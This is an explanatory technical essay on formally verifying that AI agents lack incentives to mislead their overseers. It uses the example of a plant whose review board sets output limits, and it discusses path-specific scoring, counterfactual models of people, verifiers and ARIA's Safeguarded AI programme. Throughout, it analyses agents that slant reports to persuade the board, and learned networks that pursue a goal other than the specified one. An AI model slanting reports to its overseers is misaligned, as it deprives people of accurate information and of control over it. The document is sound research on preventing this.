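The easiest check at the plant is the graphical test for incentives, which a program can run using only the causal diagram. The test finds a path from the report through the real board to the score under ordinary scoring, but none under path-specific scoring, where only the simulated board affects the score.

But the diagram may not match the code. Suppose the simulation loads the board's current mood from a database after the board has read the report. The simulated board will now relax the limit with probability 0.8 after a slanted report, even though the diagram shows no path from the report to the simulated board.

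A check of the code would find this leak. The verifier takes two copies of the scoring program, gives them the same starting state and random inputs but different reports, and tries to prove that the simulated board always responds identically. The proof fails here because there is a counterexample. When the board's random number is 0.5, the simulated board keeps the limit after a plain report but relaxes it after a slanted one.

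Neither check needs an accurate model of the board, because the incentive disappears whichever board the designers simulate. Limiting what happens to the real board does need one. The designers might require that

|P(relaxed limit under the agent's policy) − P(relaxed limit after a plain report)| ≤ 0.05.

The table compares the three checks for a single report.

| Agent | Diagram | Code | Bound on the real board |
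|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on total output, slanting costs 5 units | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Scored on total output, slanting costs 40 units | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Path-specific, slanting costs 5 units | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Path-specific, with the quick template for slanted reports | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Path-specific, with the leaking simulation | Passes if the diagram omits the leak | Fails | Fails |

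The second agent sends a plain report only because slanting it takes too many resources, so a bound on outcomes does not detect its incentive to slant. The fourth agent has no incentive to mislead the board but does so as a side effect, which only the bound detects.

The bound, like the caps that Kanwal and Tran propose, can forbid an honest warning unless the designers limit only increases or include such warnings in the reference policy.

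The designers also have to limit the total shift over time. If they compared each report with a plain report to the board as it was at that point, fourteen reports that each added 0.05 could raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.8 without breaking the rule.

### A set of possible boards

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable. Small errors also accumulate. If a model of the board had a 0.1% chance of being wrong on any given day, a guarantee that depended on it would have only about a 69% chance of holding for a year.

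They suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification for every one. This works well for rules about single runs. For example, a verifier can prove that output stays within the limit whatever the board decides.

Comparing two runs is harder. Suppose the designers know only that the board relaxes the limit with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 after a plain report. If the verifier chooses a board separately for each run, it can compare 0.2 in one with 0.05 in the other. That difference of 0.15 would break the 0.05 bound even if the agent sent exactly the baseline report. The verifier therefore has to use the same board in both runs.

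Dalrymple's original thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme (2024) treats unknowns this way. Its example specification limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone, with the unknowns resolved so that the person would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

Even correct probabilities don't determine how the same board would have responded to a different report. For example, if the agent can present honest readings as charts or as text, and the board relaxes the limit half the time after either, two models fit these facts.

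| Model of the board | Random number below 0.5 | Random number of 0.5 or more | How often the format changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Relaxes the limit after either format | Keeps the limit after either format | Never |
| Contrary | Relaxes it only after charts | Relaxes it only after text | Always |

The two models make the same predictions for every experiment that shows the board one format at a time. A bound on the change in probability holds in both, because the change is zero. A bound on how often the format changes the board's decision holds only in the steady model. A verifier given only that model could prove the second bound, but the proof would depend on a choice of model that no data supported.

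To cover both possibilities, the set has to contain complete response rules, each of which specifies what the board would do after every report. The verifier can then look for the worst case. If the board relaxes the limit with probability p after one report and q after another, the share of occasions on which the choice of report changes the decision lies between

|p − q| and min(p + q, 2 − p − q).

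For the plain and slanted reports, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, the range is 0.7 to 0.9, which is enough to reject the slanted report without knowing which rule the board follows. For charts and text, the range is 0 to 1, which gives no information. The worst case is more useful for rare events. If accidents happen 1% of the time under either of two policies, at most 2% of cases have an accident under one policy but not the other.

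### Counterfactuals in Markov decision processes

A similar ambiguity arises at every step of a Markov decision process, the model of repeated decisions that underlies the path-specific objective. Researchers in this area usually take a recorded run and ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Many of them use the Gumbel-max model. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each possible next state's probability, and the state with the highest total occurs. After observing a step, the analyst keeps only the random numbers that could have produced it and reuses them with a different action. The answer is definite only because the analyst has chosen one causal model from the many that fit.

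*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) points out that the recorded run can also stop influencing the counterfactual. If the imagined run reaches a state from which none of the real run's possible next states can follow, the record provides no information about what comes next in a Gumbel-max model, and the supposed counterfactual is then an ordinary forecast. The paper's algorithm removes actions that lead to such states, which can reduce the reward.

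In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) calculate the range of answers across all causal models instead of choosing one. In principle, this means listing every rule that assigns a next state to each combination of state and action. A board with two possible reports and two possible decisions has four such rules, but a system with 10 states and 2 actions has 10²⁰. They prove that short formulas give the same range without listing the rules.

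Suppose the plant's board relaxed the limit after a slanted report. By these formulas, the probability that it would also have done so after a plain report is between 0 and 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5%. Lally and colleagues usually add two assumptions, which narrow the range to 10–12.5%. One of them, counterfactual monotonicity, rules out cases where observing an outcome makes that outcome less likely in the imagined run.

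That may be wrong for people. The boards that relax the limit after a plain report might be the same ones that distrust a reassuring report. Users can drop the assumptions, but the ranges are often wide even with them. Their average width was 0.55 in a noisy grid world and 0.08 in a more predictable version.

Those formulas require exact transition probabilities. The method in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) needs only a range for each probability, which brings it closer to a set-valued model of people. In one test, the paper estimates the return of a policy whose true return is 333.

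| What the analyst knows | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from 10,000 recorded runs | 183 | 398 |
| Estimates from 1,000,000 recorded runs | 241 | 389 |
| The exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data narrows the range towards 249 to 387 but no further, because the remaining uncertainty is about which causal model is right.

Both methods change the agent's action and let everything else respond. To compute a path-specific score, they would have to be extended so that the overseers respond to one action and the rest of the world to another. The 2026 method also does not yet handle complex requirements about the order of events.

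Planning for the worst case does not by itself remove the incentive to influence people. Suppose the chance that the limit is relaxed is between 0.05 and 0.2 after a plain report and between 0.7 and 0.9 after a slanted one. An agent that assumes the lowest chance in each range expects 60 + 62 = 122 units from the plain report and 55 + 88 = 143 from the slanted one, so it chooses the slanted one. To remove the incentive, the designers have to use the plain report's range for both reports, which lowers the slanted report's score to 55 + 62 = 117.

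### The limit for scoring and the limit in force

The designers of a path-specific system must distinguish between two limits. The agent ranks its options using the limit the simulated board would set, but the verifier must ensure that the plant stays within the limit the real board has set.

Suppose an inspector finds a crack at noon and the board cuts the limit from 60 units to 40. The simulation from that morning still has a limit of 60. If a programmer has stored both limits in one variable called "limit", the verifier may approve 60 units, which would violate the board's order.

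Dalrymple's thesis proposes two safeguards that suit the current limit. A fast verifier checks the system while it runs, and a backup policy with stronger guarantees takes over when verification fails. At the plant, the backup could idle the machines whenever the verifier can't confirm the limit. The verifier also needs to read the limit from a record the agent can't edit.

The verifier can itself bring back the incentive. The thesis also suggests shielding, in which training never considers actions that the verifier would reject. If the shield uses the real board's limit, an agent that persuades the board gets more of its high-output plans approved. This creates a new path:

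report → real board → limit in force → approved plans → score

The designers can close the path by using the simulated limit to score plans and the real limit when the agent acts. The diagram they check must therefore include the verifier.

Enforcing the real limit prevents disobedience, but it does nothing about a board that the agent has misled.

### What a proof leaves open about a learned agent

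The checks of the diagram and the code cover how the score works. If the agent is a planner that calculates this score for every option and picks the best, they also cover its choices. They don't cover the choices of a neural network trained on the score, because it may have learned to pursue something else. Dalrymple and colleagues count this among the central problems of AI safety, since a system can fail to adopt even a correctly specified goal.

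Their answer is to verify what the system does. If its outputs satisfy the specification in the world model, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the network. This can verify a bound on the board's decisions, but good outputs do not show what objective the network is pursuing.

Suppose one network has learned the path-specific objective and another has learned to maximise total output. While slanting a report costs 40 units, both send plain reports, so a verifier that checks only that cost will approve both. If a new tool reduces the cost to 5 units, the second network will start slanting its reports. A proof covering every cost from 1 to 40 units would have distinguished the two networks, but only if someone had thought to include the cost in the world model.

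The plant's engineers could have the network only propose reports, while a short verified program scores them with the path-specific objective and sends the best. The network could still influence the board by proposing only slanted reports, so the program should always add the standard plain report to the list. The plain report would then be sent, because it scores 124 and the slanted report scores 119. With the quick template, however, a slanted report scores 126 and would still be sent, so the engineers would also need the bound on the real board.

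### Tools for checking causal claims

Several recent tools check counterfactual statements automatically, mostly through model checking, in which a program tests whether a logical formula holds throughout a mathematical model. *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) introduces a logic for causes that act over time, with an efficient checking procedure. Its models can contain feedback loops, such as an agent reporting to a board that limits the agent.

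A requirement for overseers may also need a counterfactual inside a statement about time, such as "on every day, if the agent had sent a plain report, the board would eventually have set the same limit". *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) presents what its authors believe is the first algorithm for checking a logic that freely combines counterfactuals with statements about time. Earlier methods allowed counterfactuals only at the outermost level of a formula.

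Such checks can take a lot of computation. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) proves that checking statements in its language is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. The paper's method had not yet been implemented. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) addresses counterfactual queries in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probabilities.

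All these tools need a causal model to start from. They could correctly check a model of either the steady board or the contrary one, but they could not determine which model describes the real board.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million programme is a large public attempt to build the tools needed for guaranteed safe AI. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple originally planned to demonstrate a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would verify autonomous agents before they ran something like an electricity grid. This would have been a natural setting for testing a specification about overseers.

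In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for specialised machine learning, and it later put the money into its toolkit for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to its programme page, ARIA also dropped a planned round of applications in physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, thinks international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before.

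Ammann's plan includes counterfactual specifications, which limit the probability of harm compared with an AI system that does nothing. For overseers, a plain report is a better baseline than doing nothing. The plan also calls for models that can represent both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to, as a set of possible boards would require. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents in the world.

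The applications are now narrower. According to ARIA's funding page, in December 2026 the programme was accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team would then attack the software. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall. Such projects can make proofs easier to produce and more reliable, but proving a firewall secure doesn't require a model of how a review board would have responded to a different report.
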